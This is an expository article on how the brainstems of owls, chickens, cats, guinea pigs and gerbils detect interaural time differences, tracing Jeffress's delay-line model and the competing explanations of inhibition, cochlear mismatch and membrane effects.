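(4 × 5 × 40 + 2 × 10 × 60 + 1 × 5 × 80) / (4 × 5 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 5) = 53 degrees

For a source straight ahead, the cells on the two sides balance and the average is correct.

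The average of the cells' preferred directions, weighted by their firing, exactly equals the Bayesian estimate if two conditions hold. The number of cells that prefer each direction must be proportional to that direction's prior probability, and each cell's firing must be proportional to the probability of the evidence if the source were in the cell's preferred direction. The Bayesian estimate here is the average of the possible directions, weighted by their probabilities given the evidence. Fischer and Peña found that the owl's map is consistent with the model that fits its head turns. Turns that fall short of the source would be weaker evidence on their own, because an owl might make large turns in stages.

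This account keeps the map but changes how the brain reads it. A cell's position still indicates a direction, but the owl's turn depends on all the active cells and on how many cells represent each region. Two other experiments support a role for the map. Hermann Wagner made small lesions in the maps of three owls, and their head turns became unrelated to the position of the sound. He could predict the affected directions from the location of the damage. In 2003 Bala, Spitzer and Takahashi used the widening of an owl's pupils to test whether the owl noticed that a repeated sound had moved. The smallest shift the owls detected was about 3 degrees, and the change in activity across the map's neurons accounted for this threshold.

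Small movements may be easier to detect from the slopes of the cells' response curves than from their peaks. McAlpine and Grothe see no reason in principle why owls could not use slopes as well.

### Where the fit ends

The owl's fit to Jeffress's model depends on high frequencies. A detector's response falls from its maximum to its minimum over half a cycle, which is 83 µs at 6 kHz but 500 µs at 1 kHz. The owl's ITDs span about 336 µs from one side to the other, so a cell tuned to 1 kHz responds to much of that range and its peak provides little information about direction.

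Singheiser and colleagues report that the midbrain map has almost no cells tuned below 2.5 kHz. The owl's central nucleus does contain them, but some have best ITDs too long for the owl's head to produce, and a few have best ITDs of more than half a cycle. A theory in which head size and frequency determine the most efficient arrangement of cells explained no more than 20 per cent of these low-frequency data. The function of the unnaturally long best ITDs is unknown.

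Frequencies below 3 kHz reach the owl's forebrain through a separate pathway. Neurons there represent direction coarsely, and researchers have found no map of auditory space there. So even in the owl, Jeffress's model describes only one of two routes, the one that supports precise localization.

Chickens hear mostly lower frequencies, and their cells depart further from the model. Palanca-Castan and Köppl (2015), in *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis*, reported 124 recordings from nucleus laminaris in 25 chickens. At middle and high frequencies, the orderly arrangement remained, but they concluded that the slopes of the response curves, rather than their peaks, represented the ITD. Below several hundred hertz, no existing model fitted the data. One cell tuned to 700 Hz had a best ITD of 519 µs, nearly three times the 180 µs that, according to later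 work, is enough to cover the chicken's range on one side.

In a modelling study, *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit*, Fischer and Seidl (2014) found a similar limit. They calculated the smallest change in ITD that a single cell in nucleus laminaris could resolve. At very low frequencies, this change was too large for one cell to distinguish ITDs that occur in nature, but cells tuned above 1 kHz did well.

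### How the circuit gets its settings

Jeffress did not explain how axons acquire the right delays, or how each ITD comes to represent a direction. Owls face the second problem because the relationship between ITD and direction depends on the size of the head and the shape of the feathers.

Knudsen and his colleagues raised young owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The birds could not compensate by moving their eyes. Over about two months, the neurons in the auditory map changed their preferred ITDs to match the shifted view. Neurons in the lateral shell, which send input to the map, kept their normal preferred ITDs, so the change had to occur after the shell. Later studies found that the axons between the shell and the map had grown in a new pattern. The owl therefore uses vision to calibrate which direction each ITD indicates.

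At first, owls older than about 200 days seemed to have lost most of this ability. But adults adjusted more when experimenters increased the shift in small steps, and those that hunted live mice adjusted five times as much as those that ate dead ones.

The delays in nucleus laminaris can also change early in life. In 2024 Carr, Wang and colleagues reported raising owls with an insert in one ear that delayed and weakened sound. By adulthood, the ITD map on that side of the brain had shifted to compensate, but only in frequency regions that had not yet responded to sound when the insert went in. The map on the other side had not changed. This suggests an owl's brain adjusts the delays from each ear separately.

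Egawa, Hiraga and colleagues (2025) examined what controls the speed of the delay lines in chickens. In *Regional heterogeneities of oligodendrocytes underlie biased Ranvier node spacing along single axons*, they traced the axons that cross the brain to the opposite nucleus laminaris. The gaps in the myelin were about 211 µm apart on the way across but only 64 µm apart near the nucleus, although the axons were equally thick in both places. This spacing speeds the signal over the long crossing and slows it where the delays must differ from cell to cell.

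The difference came from oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin. Those along the crossing made about three long sheaths each, while those near the nucleus made between six and seven short ones. Egawa and colleagues tested whether signals from the axons control this by using a toxin to block transmitter release in about 90 per cent of the neurons that send these axons. The sheaths near the nucleus kept their length, but fewer new oligodendrocytes formed there, and the share of axon without myelin rose from 5 to 16 per cent. The team measured anatomy, not the speed of spikes, so the effect on timing is an inference. If it is right, the delay that Jeffress attributed to an axon's length also depends on the oligodendrocytes that myelinate it.

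## Mammals appear to fit the model, then do not, 1990 to 2011

In 1990, the year of Carr and Konishi's full study of the owl, Tom Yin and J. C. K. Chan published recordings from the cat that seemed to show the same kind of circuit as the owl's. Within a decade, two groups of anatomists had stained axons in the cat's brainstem that looked like delay lines. But in 2001, recordings from several hundred neurons in guinea pigs showed a pattern that Jeffress's model does not predict. A closer look at the cat's axons later weakened the anatomical evidence as well.

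### A map and delay lines in the cat

Few physiologists have recorded from single neurons in the medial superior olive (MSO). Joris and Yin (2007), in *A matter of time*, suspect that potassium channels in these cells electrically isolate the cell body from the axon, which would make spikes hard to pick up. Most groups record instead from the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, which receives direct input from the MSO on the same side of the brain.

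Yin and Chan recorded from the cat's MSO. The cells detected coincidences with pure tones, as Goldberg and Brown had found in the dog, and with other sounds. Most fired best when the sound reached the opposite ear first. Their best ITDs were mostly between 0 and 400 µs, which is about the range a cat's head produces for sounds on one side. The left and right nuclei together could therefore cover both sides of space.

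Yin and Chan also noted each cell's position in the nucleus. Cells near the front had best ITDs close to zero and cells further back had longer ones, as expected if the nucleus contains Jeffress's map. But the values scattered widely around this trend. According to Joris and Yin, no other study had looked for the gradient in single MSO neurons by 2007. A small study in 2003 that recorded from several cells at once concluded that any map there is coarse at best.

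Smith, Joris and Yin (1993) then traced the inputs to the cat's MSO in *Projections of physiologically characterized spherical bushy cell axons from the cochlear nucleus*. They recorded from single axons of spherical bushy cells, which relay the signal from the auditory nerve, and then injected each axon with a stain through the same pipette. In the MSO on the opposite side of the brain, the branches to the front of the nucleus were shorter than those to the back. A longer path from the opposite ear gives a cell a longer best ITD, so this pattern matched Yin and Chan's map. The branches to the MSO on the same side showed no such order, but a gradient from one ear is enough to produce a map, as in the chicken.

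In *Axons from anteroventral cochlear nucleus that terminate in medial superior olive*, Beckius, Batra and Oliver (1999) instead injected a tracer into the cochlear nucleus, where the bushy cells lie, and followed individual axons to their endings. Some axons to the opposite MSO again had longer branches towards the back. Some axons to the MSO on the same side had a weaker gradient in the reverse direction, as in the usual drawing of Jeffress's model. Other axons on both sides ended in a patch about as wide as one cell's dendrites, too small to form a delay line.

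The two anatomical studies had different weaknesses. Smith and his colleagues knew which frequency each axon carried, but the stain seldom filled an axon's branches on both sides of the brain. Beckius and her colleagues filled 17 axons well, but the axons came from only two cats, and the group had no recordings from them. Neither group timed spikes at different points along an axon, which Carr and Konishi had done in the owl, so both had to infer the delays from anatomy.

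### Measuring the cat's axons again

In 2011 Shotaro Karino, Smith, Yin and Joris published a computer reconstruction of the axons from the 1993 study. It covered 14 axons from 12 cats, with nine sets of branches in the opposite MSO and seven in the MSO on the same side.

In the opposite MSO, six of the nine sets got reliably longer towards the back of the nucleus. In the MSO on the same side, four of the seven sets got longer towards the front, as Jeffress's drawing requires, but the other three got longer towards the back. If the paths from both ears lengthen in the same direction, the delays partly cancel.

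The delays were also short. Karino's team estimated conduction speed from the thickness of the axons. By those estimates, each extra millimetre of branch adds about 52 µs in axons to the opposite side. In the six orderly sets, the branches lengthened by an average of 0.91 millimetres for every millimetre along the nucleus, which gives a delay of about 47 µs per millimetre of nucleus. Spreading the cat's range of ITDs along an MSO 3 to 4 millimetres long requires about 100 µs per millimetre. The owl's much slower axons supply about 230 µs per millimetre. Branches from the same-side ear could make up the cat's shortfall, but only where they run in the right direction.

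No axon spanned the full length of the nucleus, and most of those from the opposite side covered about half of it. A complete map would therefore need several axons laid end to end, with each one's delays continuing from those of the last. Some axons tuned to similar frequencies seemed to fit together in this way and others did not, but they came from different cats, so a mismatch might reflect differences between the animals.

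Karino's team confirmed the gradient in most of the axons from the opposite ear, but doubted that it was large or orderly enough to produce the best ITDs found in recordings. Their conduction speeds were rough estimates, because they could not measure the spacing of the gaps in the myelin, and that spacing strongly affects conduction speed in birds. At least one later review goes too far in citing this work as showing that cats have no delay lines.

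The reconstruction did help explain why most cells prefer sounds that reach the opposite ear first. The path from that ear was on average 6.6 millimetres longer, which adds an estimated 290 µs of delay. But every cell shares this delay, so it cannot create a map.

### Guinea pigs and one eighth of a cycle

Guinea pigs hear low frequencies well, but their heads produce ITDs of only about 150 µs to either side. In 1992 Alan Palmer and colleagues reported that best ITDs in the guinea pig's inferior colliculus were distributed much like those in the cat, although the cat's head produces a range of ITDs more than twice as wide. Many of the guinea pig's neurons therefore responded most strongly to delays longer than a single source in a quiet place can produce.

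In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Palmer reported a pattern in these values. They had recorded from 520 neurons in the left inferior colliculus of 133 anaesthetized guinea pigs over three years, partly for other studies. They played identical bursts of noise to both ears through earphones and varied the ITD in 51 steps, over a range equal to three cycles of each neuron's preferred frequency.

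Of the 520 neurons, 432 fired most when the noise reached the opposite ear first, and 31 when it reached the ear on the same side first. The other 57 had a distinctive ITD at which they fired least. Most neurons with a best ITD, the ITD at which they fired most, had one between 150 and 300 µs, outside the guinea pig's range, and few had one near zero.

The order appeared when the team sorted the neurons by preferred frequency. Neurons that preferred the lowest frequencies had the longest best ITDs, and those that preferred the highest had the shortest. As a fraction of a cycle, however, the average best ITD was about the same at every frequency. McAlpine's later papers put this fraction at about one eighth, which gives a simple rule for a preferred frequency f:

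best ITD = 1 / (8f)

At 500 Hz a cycle lasts 2000 µs, so the rule gives 250 µs. The table compares the rule with the physiological ranges of three species. The human column is hypothetical because the recordings came from guinea pigs.

| Preferred frequency | Best ITD by the rule | Gerbil (±130 µs) | Guinea pig (±150 µs) | Human (about ±650 µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 500 µs | Outside | Outside | Inside |
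| 500 Hz | 250 µs | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| 1000 Hz | 125 µs | Just inside | Inside | Inside |

By this rule, best ITDs fall within an animal's range only above about 960 Hz in a gerbil and about 830 Hz in a guinea pig. In a person, they would do so above about 190 Hz.

Jeffress's place code needs cells for many directions in every frequency band, so falling inside the range is not enough. If human cells followed the rule exactly, those tuned to 250 Hz would all prefer a source about 41 degrees to the side, by the low-frequency formula for a sphere. Those tuned to 500 Hz would prefer 19 degrees, and those tuned to 1000 Hz would prefer 9 degrees. No cell's response to a 500 Hz tone would peak at 60 degrees.

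A physiologist who recorded from all three groups in this example and plotted their best ITDs on a single axis could miss the pattern. The values would range from 125 to 500 µs and look like the graded set of delays Jeffress proposed, even though each frequency band contributes only one value.

McAlpine's team also measured where each neuron's response changed most steeply with ITD. Of the 432 neurons that responded most when sound reached the opposite ear first, 346 had a steeper slope on the side of the peak nearer zero ITD. The steepest part usually lay within the guinea pig's natural range of ITDs, close to the midline.

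At low frequencies, a small animal gets more information from the slope of a cell's tuning curve than from its peak. By the formula for an ideal detector, a cell tuned to 250 Hz with a best ITD of zero fires only 1 per cent less for a source at the edge of the guinea pig's range than for one straight ahead. It also responds equally to left and right. If its best ITD is 500 µs, its output rises steadily by about 13 per cent from one edge of the range to the other. McAlpine's team therefore suggested that the brain reads direction from the overall activity of broad groups of cells, possibly by comparing the two sides, as in the hemispheric code.

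They did not reject coincidence detection, which remained consistent with their data. Because the MSO is arranged by frequency, they inferred that the difference in delay between the two ears must change along that arrangement. But they had recorded in the midbrain, and could not rule out further processing between the MSO and there. Recordings from the gerbil MSO, published in 2002 and 2008, showed the same dependence on frequency.

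### A fixed delay or a fixed phase

The one-eighth rule compares different cells, each tested with noise. A separate prediction of Jeffress's model is that a single cell's best ITD stays the same when an experimenter changes the frequency of a tone.

A population could follow the one-eighth rule whether each of its cells had a fixed delay or preferred a fixed fraction of a cycle. McAlpine's team stated that cells with a fixed delay followed the same trend, and that their result did not mean individual neurons changed their best ITDs with frequency.

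Real cells can combine a fixed delay with a fixed phase, and physiologists separate the two with the formula

best ITD = characteristic phase / frequency + characteristic delay

The characteristic phase is a fraction of a cycle and the characteristic delay is a time. Multiplying both sides by frequency gives the cell's best phase, again as a fraction of a cycle:

best phase = characteristic phase + characteristic delay × frequency

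This forms a straight line when plotted against frequency. The line's slope is the characteristic delay, and its intercept on the vertical axis is the characteristic phase.

*Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears* (2015) describes a neuron in a cat's inferior colliculus with a best ITD of 345 µs at 600 Hz and 158 µs at 900 Hz.

1. **Convert to phase.** At 600 Hz, 0.000345 × 600 is 0.207 of a cycle. At 900 Hz, 0.000158 × 900 is 0.142 of a cycle.
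2. **Find the slope.** The phase falls by 0.065 of a cycle over 300 Hz, so the characteristic delay is −0.065 / 300 seconds, or about −216 µs.
3. **Extend the line to zero frequency.** The characteristic phase is 0.207 + 0.000216 × 600, or about 0.34 of a cycle.

At 600 Hz, the phase term adds 561 µs and the delay term subtracts 216 µs, which leaves 345 µs. At 900 Hz, the phase term adds 374 µs and the delay term still subtracts 216 µs, which leaves 158 µs.

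Jeffress's model requires a characteristic phase of zero because the difference between two axonal delays is a fixed time. Expressed as a phase, that time is proportional to frequency, so the line of phase against frequency must pass through zero. The model predicts that this neuron would still prefer 345 µs at 900 Hz, but it barely responded to that ITD.

Measurements at two frequencies cannot establish that the relation is a straight line, because a line fits any two points. A midbrain neuron's best ITD can also shift with frequency even if every cell that supplies it has a fixed delay. For example, it might receive input from one MSO cell tuned to 600 Hz with a best ITD of 345 µs and another tuned to 900 Hz with a best ITD of 158 µs. Each input dominates at its own frequency, so the midbrain neuron's delay seems to change with frequency. In 1998 McAlpine and colleagues reported evidence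 that many midbrain neurons combine inputs in this way.

Recordings from the MSO itself are therefore better evidence. In 2008, Michael Pecka and colleagues measured 48 cells in the gerbil's MSO and found characteristic phases spread almost evenly between minus a quarter and plus a quarter of a cycle. At 500 Hz, a quarter of a cycle is 500 µs, nearly four times the largest ITD a gerbil's head produces. Axons alone cannot produce these shifts, so something else must contribute, such as inhibition or a mismatch between the frequencies a cell receives from the two ears.

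A characteristic phase might even be useful, because the ITD from a fixed source varies with frequency, as the title of the 2015 paper indicates. A cell that always prefers the same place would therefore need a best ITD that varies too. On a sphere, ITDs at low frequencies are at most 1.5 times those at high ones. The cat neuron's best ITD changed by a factor of 2.2 between 600 and 900 Hz, so a plain sphere cannot explain the whole shift.

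### Replies in defence of the model

Joris and Yin replied that Jeffress's model had not predicted the link between frequency and best ITD but could still be compatible with it. They distinguished the average best ITD in a frequency band from the spread around it, and argued that describing the data as a narrow cluster around an eighth of a cycle leaves out much of the variation.

In cats, which have larger heads than guinea pigs, best ITDs cover the whole physiological range and beyond in every frequency band up to about 1.5 kHz. Even in guinea pigs, best ITDs are spread widely enough to cover the animal's range, except perhaps below 300 Hz. A place code needs this spread, whereas the one-eighth rule describes only the average best ITD. The clearest exception was the 2002 study of the gerbil's MSO, which found no best ITDs inside the animal's range in cells tuned below 800 Hz, but it included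 only 16 neurons.

Other species were harder to judge because nobody had sorted the data by frequency. In rabbits, for example, best ITDs varied widely for any given low-frequency sound, but researchers had not published how they varied with the cells' preferred frequencies. Pooling cells with different preferred frequencies can make a narrow range of best ITDs in each band look broad, so the rabbit data could not settle the question.

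Best ITDs beyond the physiological range may also help listeners pick out a sound among echoes and competing noises. Joris and van der Heijden cite experiments that suggest people have internal delays of up to 2 or 3 milliseconds. If these delays are useful, cells with very long best ITDs are not evidence against Jeffress's mechanism, although their peaks cannot indicate the direction of a single source.

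Delay lines could still explain the data if they were longer in low-frequency bands. Joris and Yin called this an unappealing assumption, made to fit the data, but one that anatomists could test. The 2011 reconstruction showed no sign of longer delays at lower frequencies. This was a weak test, however, because only two of the axons in the 1993 study carried frequencies below 1 kHz, where the longest best ITDs occur.

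Longer axons would still not explain why best ITDs rarely exceed half a cycle of the cell's preferred frequency. Half a cycle is 1000 µs at 500 Hz and 250 µs at 2000 Hz. Suppose a cat had a cell tuned to 2000 Hz with an axonal delay of 400 µs, which is within the range its head produces. The cell's response would repeat every 500 µs, so it would also peak at −100 µs, which is closer to zero. Recordings seldom show such cells. Jeffress's mechanism does not predict this limit, because an axon can be any length, whatever frequency it carries.

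Reviewers who agree on most of these findings still disagree about the model. Joris and Yin wrote that the evidence "largely supports Jeffress' model", though it was weakest for the map, which they considered the model's main feature. Leibold and Grothe (2015), in *Sound localization with microsecond precision in mammals*, wrote that most of its predictions for mammals "could not be verified or have been disproved". They disagree partly because they give different weight to coincidence detection, which Jeffress got right but which Békésy's theory could also use. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* (2025) still describes coincidence detection in the MSO as generally accepted and the origin of the internal delays as under debate.

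### Ears that evolved separately

Grothe and Pecka argue that researchers were wrong to expect the owl's circuit in mammals, because birds and mammals evolved the ability to locate airborne sound separately.

All but very small animals need an eardrum and a middle ear to hear airborne sound well, because their jaw and skull bones are too heavy for sound waves in air to move. According to Grothe and Pecka, fossils and embryos indicate that eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of frogs, birds and mammals, roughly 210 to 230 million years ago. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals had inner ears that could detect vibrations through the ground or its bones, but it had no eardrums. It therefore had little use for a circuit that compares when airborne sound reaches each ear.

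The two lineages also started with different cues. Birds descend from archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and dinosaurs. Early archosaurs were mostly large and had a single middle-ear bone, which favours low frequencies. At those frequencies, their heads produced little difference in level between the ears, but the ITDs were several hundred microseconds, and more than a millisecond in some dinosaurs. An early circuit could have detected such long ITDs without being as precise as a modern owl's.

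Early mammals were smaller than laboratory mice, and their three small middle-ear bones carried sounds of up to about 20 kHz. Their heads produced ITDs of less than 50 µs but substantial differences in level between the ears. Grothe and Pecka conclude that mammals first located sounds by level, using the lateral superior olive, a nucleus next to the MSO. The ear on the same side excites its cells, and the opposite ear inhibits them. Every land mammal studied has this nucleus in much the same form, whereas the MSO varies greatly in size and shape. Birds compare levels in a different part of the brainstem, with different wiring.

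In this account, mammals began to use ITDs only later, when some grew larger and needed to hear low-frequency calls over long distances. The older level circuit already relied on precisely timed excitation and inhibition, and in cats its low-frequency cells respond to microsecond changes in ITD. The MSO could have evolved from that circuit by adding excitation from the opposite ear and inhibition from the same side. The owl's nucleus laminaris and the mammalian MSO would then resemble each other because they do the same job.

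The argument is a good reason not to assume that results from owls apply to mammals. It cannot show that mammals lack delay lines, because separate lineages often evolve the same solution, as birds and mammals did with coincidence detectors. Fossils preserve the size of a head and the bones of an ear but not the connections between neurons, so researchers must use living animals to infer the order in which the circuits evolved. Grothe and Pecka made the argument in 2014, when they already knew that the mammalian data did not match the owl's.

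Frequency is a competing explanation. McAlpine's team suggested that a peak might mark direction in an owl but not in a guinea pig, because cells have narrower peaks at the high frequencies that owls use. Other birds provide a partial test, because they share the owl's ancestry but many hear lower frequencies. Some low-frequency cells in chickens and owls have best ITDs outside the range that the head can produce, even though both birds have delay lines. Separate ancestry may therefore explain differences in wiring, such as mammals' strong, precisely timed inhibition, better than it explains where the best ITDs fall.

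## What creates the delay in mammals, 2002 to 2026

If axons alone do not set the best ITDs of mammalian neurons, something else must delay the signal from one ear. Physiologists have proposed precisely timed inhibition, a mismatch between the two cochleas, the neuron's membrane, and dendrites of unequal length. They have tested these ideas mostly in the gerbil. Its largest natural ITD is only about 130 µs, so even an effect of 20 or 30 µs matters.

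A complete explanation has to cover several facts about the medial superior olive (MSO). Most of its cells respond most strongly to sounds that reach the opposite ear first. Cells tuned to lower frequencies tend to have longer best ITDs, but best ITD also varies among cells tuned to the same frequency. A mechanism can explain one of these facts without explaining the others.

### Inhibition that arrives first

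Besides excitation, each MSO cell receives inhibition from both ears on or near its cell body. Inhibition driven by the opposite ear comes through a neighbouring nucleus, the medial nucleus of the trapezoid body, and inhibition driven by the same-side ear comes through the lateral nucleus. Both pathways release the transmitter glycine.

The inhibition from the opposite ear crosses one more synapse than the excitation does, which adds a delay, but the axons on its route are thicker and therefore faster, as Grothe pointed out to Physics Today. Plauška (2021), in *Sound Source Localization Mechanisms in Gerbil Medial Superior Olive*, describes the extra synapse as a calyx of Held, a very large terminal that usually connects one axon to one cell. It passes on spikes quickly, like the large terminals in the bird's nucleus magnocellularis.

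Antje Brand, Grothe, McAlpine and colleagues blocked the inhibition in living gerbils and published the results in *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding* (2002). They recorded spikes from single MSO cells while playing tones at different ITDs. They then used a weak electric current to push strychnine, which blocks glycine receptors, out of a pipette beside the cell.

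The best ITDs moved towards zero. In the thesis behind the paper, *Precise Temporal Processing in the Gerbil Auditory Brainstem*, Brand (2003) describes a cell tested near 1 kHz whose best ITD fell from 170 to 50 µs. Natural ITDs altered the cell's firing over 83 per cent of its full range before the drug, but over only 21 per cent during it.

Brand successfully applied strychnine to only five ITD-sensitive cells. Their average best phase fell from 0.148 to 0.021 of a cycle, which at 1 kHz is a change from 148 to 21 µs.

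Constant inhibition would be expected to lower a cell's firing at every ITD and leave the peak roughly where it was. In these cells, the inhibition had reduced firing most when the sound reached the same-side ear first. Brand and colleagues therefore proposed that the inhibition is timed to each cycle of the sound:

1. A sound in the opposite ear triggers both inhibition and excitation, and the inhibition reaches the MSO cell slightly earlier.
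2. The inhibition cancels the first part of the excitation, so the combined voltage peaks later than the excitation alone would.
3. This later peak coincides with excitation from the same-side ear only if the sound reached the opposite ear first.

One cell allowed a more direct test. It fired a single spike to a 5-millisecond sweep of falling frequency, so Brand could tell which ear had triggered the spike. When the sweep reached the same-side ear less than about 600 µs before the opposite ear, the same-side sweep triggered a spike less often than usual. The later sound was suppressing the response to the earlier one, which is possible only if inhibition from the opposite ear reaches the cell before excitation from the same-side ear makes it fire.

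Timed inhibition challenges Jeffress's delay lines, but not necessarily his place code. Physics Today mentions a model by Doug Fitzpatrick and co-workers in which inhibition makes cells sensitive to long ITDs even though their delay lines are short. If the timing of inhibition varied enough from cell to cell, it could produce the graded delays required for a map.

### Adding glycine instead of blocking it

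In 2005 Yi Zhou, Laurel Carney and Steven Colburn showed in a computer model that constant inhibition could shift the best ITD after all, provided the cell's axon started from the dendrite that receives input from the same-side ear. Signals from the opposite ear were then delayed because they had to pass through the inhibited cell body to reach the axon, while signals from the same-side ear bypassed the cell body.

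The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about the effect of adding a steady supply of glycine. In the lopsided cell, extra constant inhibition should increase the delay and push the best ITD further from zero. If the natural inhibition comes in brief, well-timed pulses, steady glycine should swamp them and bring the best ITD closer to zero.

Pecka and colleagues did this experiment in gerbils and published it in 2008. The ITD curve shifted significantly towards zero in nine of the 11 cells in which glycine had a clear effect, and the average shift across all 11 was 0.10 of a cycle. An equally acidic salt solution made no difference in the three cells they tested with it, so acidity was not the cause.

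The shape of the curves also matched what timed inhibition predicts. Strychnine raised firing mainly at ITDs where the same-side ear led, whereas glycine cut firing mainly at ITDs where the opposite ear led by a long interval. Both changes move the peak towards zero, but they act on different sides of it.

The strychnine averages came from only six cells. All the cells tested with drugs preferred frequencies below about 1200 Hz, so the result may not hold at higher frequencies, where inhibition would have to start and stop faster.

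### The search for inhibition inside the cell

Brand's and Pecka's groups recorded spikes, so they had to infer how inhibition affected the voltage inside the cell. If inhibition arrives before excitation, a voltage recording might show a dip before each rise. Two groups looked for this dip in 2013.

Michael Roberts, Stephanie Seeman and Nace Golding cut slices of gerbil brainstem thick enough to preserve the route from the auditory nerve to the MSO. When they stimulated the nerve, inhibition arrived 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds before excitation. A typical lead of 0.3 milliseconds narrowed the peak of the cell's response to different delays but did not move it. They concluded that inhibition sharpens coincidence detection but does not set the best ITD.

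Marcel van der Heijden and colleagues recorded small voltages as well as spikes in living gerbils, using pipettes pressed against MSO cells or sealed to them. They found no sign of inhibition ahead of the excitation, and the voltages from the two ears simply added. Plauška, Borst and van der Heijden (2016), in *Predicting binaural responses from monaural responses in the gerbil medial superior olive*, then used each cell's responses to one ear at a time to predict its ITD curve. The predictions captured the main features but sometimes gave the wrong height for the secondary peaks relative to the main one. The three researchers favoured simple coincidence detection between excitatory inputs.

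The missing dip is a more serious objection to timed inhibition than simple addition, which is weaker evidence than it first appears. In Brand's account, a sound in the opposite ear alone triggers both the inhibition and the excitation, so the response to that ear already contains the delay. Adding the responses to the two ears would then predict the right best ITD, whatever had caused the delay.

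Michael Myoga, Grothe and colleagues replied in 2014 with experiments on slices from adult gerbils. They used a device that calculates, moment by moment, the current a real synapse would pass and injects it into the cell. This let them choose exactly when inhibition arrived. They explained its effect by treating the excitation as a bell curve and the inhibition as a sloping line beneath it. If the bell curve has height A and standard deviation σ, and the line has slope s, the peak of their sum moves by approximately

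shift = s × σ² / A

Suppose the excitation is 10 millivolts high with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds, and the cell is recovering from earlier inhibition at 5 millivolts per millisecond. The peak comes 5 × 0.2² / 10 = 0.02 milliseconds late, or 20 µs. Doubling the duration of the excitation quadruples the delay to 80 µs. If the inhibition is still deepening when the excitation arrives, the slope is negative and the peak comes early.

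The cells behaved much like this. The table shows how inhibition from the opposite ear changed the timing at which a cell was most likely to fire.

| Arrival of inhibition relative to excitation | Change in best timing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 ms before | 41 µs towards the opposite ear leading |
| 0.2 ms before | Almost none |
| 0.1 ms after | 73 µs towards the same-side ear leading |

The middle row is close to the average lead Roberts's group measured, and both groups found that inhibition with about this timing narrows the response without moving it. Myoga's group got much larger shifts with slower excitation and added inhibition from the same-side ear. The best timing moved by up to 217 µs towards the opposite ear or 220 µs the other way, more than the gerbil's natural range. Inhibition could still shift the peak of the excitation when the inputs repeated 800 times a second.

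They also proposed that the dip is missing because the inhibition overlaps with the excitation, which hides it, at the timings that produce the largest shifts. That may well be right, but it makes timed inhibition difficult to rule out with voltage recordings.

Myoga's group chose the timings, and to get the full 217 µs, inhibition from the opposite ear had to arrive 0.4 milliseconds before excitation from that ear, while inhibition from the same-side ear had to arrive 0.2 milliseconds after excitation from that ear. The slice experiments showed that such an arrangement would work, but not that any cell in a living gerbil has it. Roberts's measured timings can't settle this either, because they came from animals 15 to 20 days old, which had only just begun to hear.

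### Coincidence detection that depends on the recent past

In 2015 Tom Franken, Philip Joris, Golding and colleagues reported voltage recordings from MSO cells in living gerbils. Like Brand and Pecka, they blocked glycine with strychnine, but they released the strychnine with pressure instead of an electric current. The best ITDs did not shift. The team suggested that strychnine driven out by a current might have side effects on the cell, such as changing its electrical resistance and how readily it fires.

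They also predicted each cell's ITD curve from its responses to one ear at a time. In many cells, the measured curve peaked at a different ITD from the predicted curve. Some of the delay must therefore have arisen after the signals from the two ears reached the cell.

Franken's group concluded that coincidence detection is not instantaneous. In an instantaneous detector, such as the ideal one in Jeffress's model, the output depends only on the inputs arriving at that moment. In the gerbil's cells, the output also depended on the voltage just beforehand. Large excitatory voltages that failed to trigger a spike were more likely to follow a small excitatory voltage.

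Potassium channels probably account for much of this. An excitatory voltage too weak to fire the cell still opens some of these channels. They stay open briefly and let current out of the cell, so a coincidence that would normally trigger a spike may not do so.

A delay can arise if the inputs from the two ears have different shapes. Suppose that in each cycle of a tone the opposite ear produces a small voltage followed by a large one, while the same-side ear produces only a large one. If the sound reaches the opposite ear first, the small voltage arrives before both large ones and makes the cell less likely to fire when they coincide. If the sound reaches the same-side ear first, the small voltage has less of a lead and reduces firing less. The cell therefore fires more than expected when the same-side ear leads, and its best ITD shifts in that direction.

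Jeffress proposed that the axons create the delay and the cell makes the comparison. In Franken's account, a single process in the cell does both. This might help explain characteristic phase, the part of a cell's internal delay that axons alone cannot produce.

It does not explain why most MSO cells prefer sounds that reach the opposite ear first, because in the group's own example the best ITD moves towards the same-side ear. It is also hard to reconcile with Plauška's 2016 results. Both groups recorded from MSO cells in living gerbils and compared the response to sound in both ears with a prediction based on the responses to each ear alone. Plauška's group found good agreement, while the other group found systematic shifts.

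### A mismatch between the cochleas

Another proposal, which Shihab Shamma and colleagues called stereausis in 1989, places the delay in the ear itself. A sound enters the cochlea at the end that responds to high frequencies, and the vibration takes time to travel to the places that respond to lower ones. If an MSO cell receives fibres from the opposite ear that are tuned slightly lower than those from the same-side ear, the signal from the opposite ear starts out later, so the delay doesn't require a longer axon.

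Stereausis has an advantage over Jeffress's delay lines in that it fits the longer best ITDs found at low frequencies. The vibration slows down as it travels along the cochlea, so a mismatch of a given size produces a longer delay among low-frequency fibres.

In 2006, Joris, van der Heijden and colleagues tested whether the cochlea could supply the delays, using recordings from single fibres of the auditory nerve. For pairs of fibres tuned to different frequencies, they used a computer to count the coincidences between spikes at different delays, much as an MSO cell might. The delay that gave the most coincidences was longer for pairs tuned to lower frequencies, as in real binaural neurons. The cochlea could therefore supply suitable delays, but recordings from the nerve could not show whether MSO cells receive inputs from fibres tuned to different frequencies.

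Benichoux, Joris and Brette (2015) later suggested that mismatched inputs could be a source of delay in the cat. This could explain why a cat neuron's best ITD can fall as the frequency of a tone rises, because the delay from the cochlea changes with frequency while the delay along an axon does not.

Plauška, van der Heijden and Borst (2017), in *A test of the stereausis hypothesis*, examined MSO cells directly in gerbils. In some cells, tuning differed enough between the ears to affect the best ITD. The researchers also bypassed the cochlea by stimulating both auditory nerves with electric pulses. The cells' preferred timing for pulses differed markedly from their preferred timing for sounds, as stereausis predicts.

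But the size of a cell's mismatch did not correlate with its best ITD. If mismatches were the main source of delay, cells with larger mismatches should have had longer best ITDs. Plauška and colleagues concluded that axonal delays dominate.

The missing correlation is good evidence against stereausis as the main mechanism, but weaker evidence that axons create the delay, because inhibition or unequal dendrites could also produce best ITDs unrelated to tuning. The electrical result is ambiguous too. Unlike a tone, a pulse makes many fibres fire at once, so it may change a cell's timing for reasons other than the loss of the cochlear delay.

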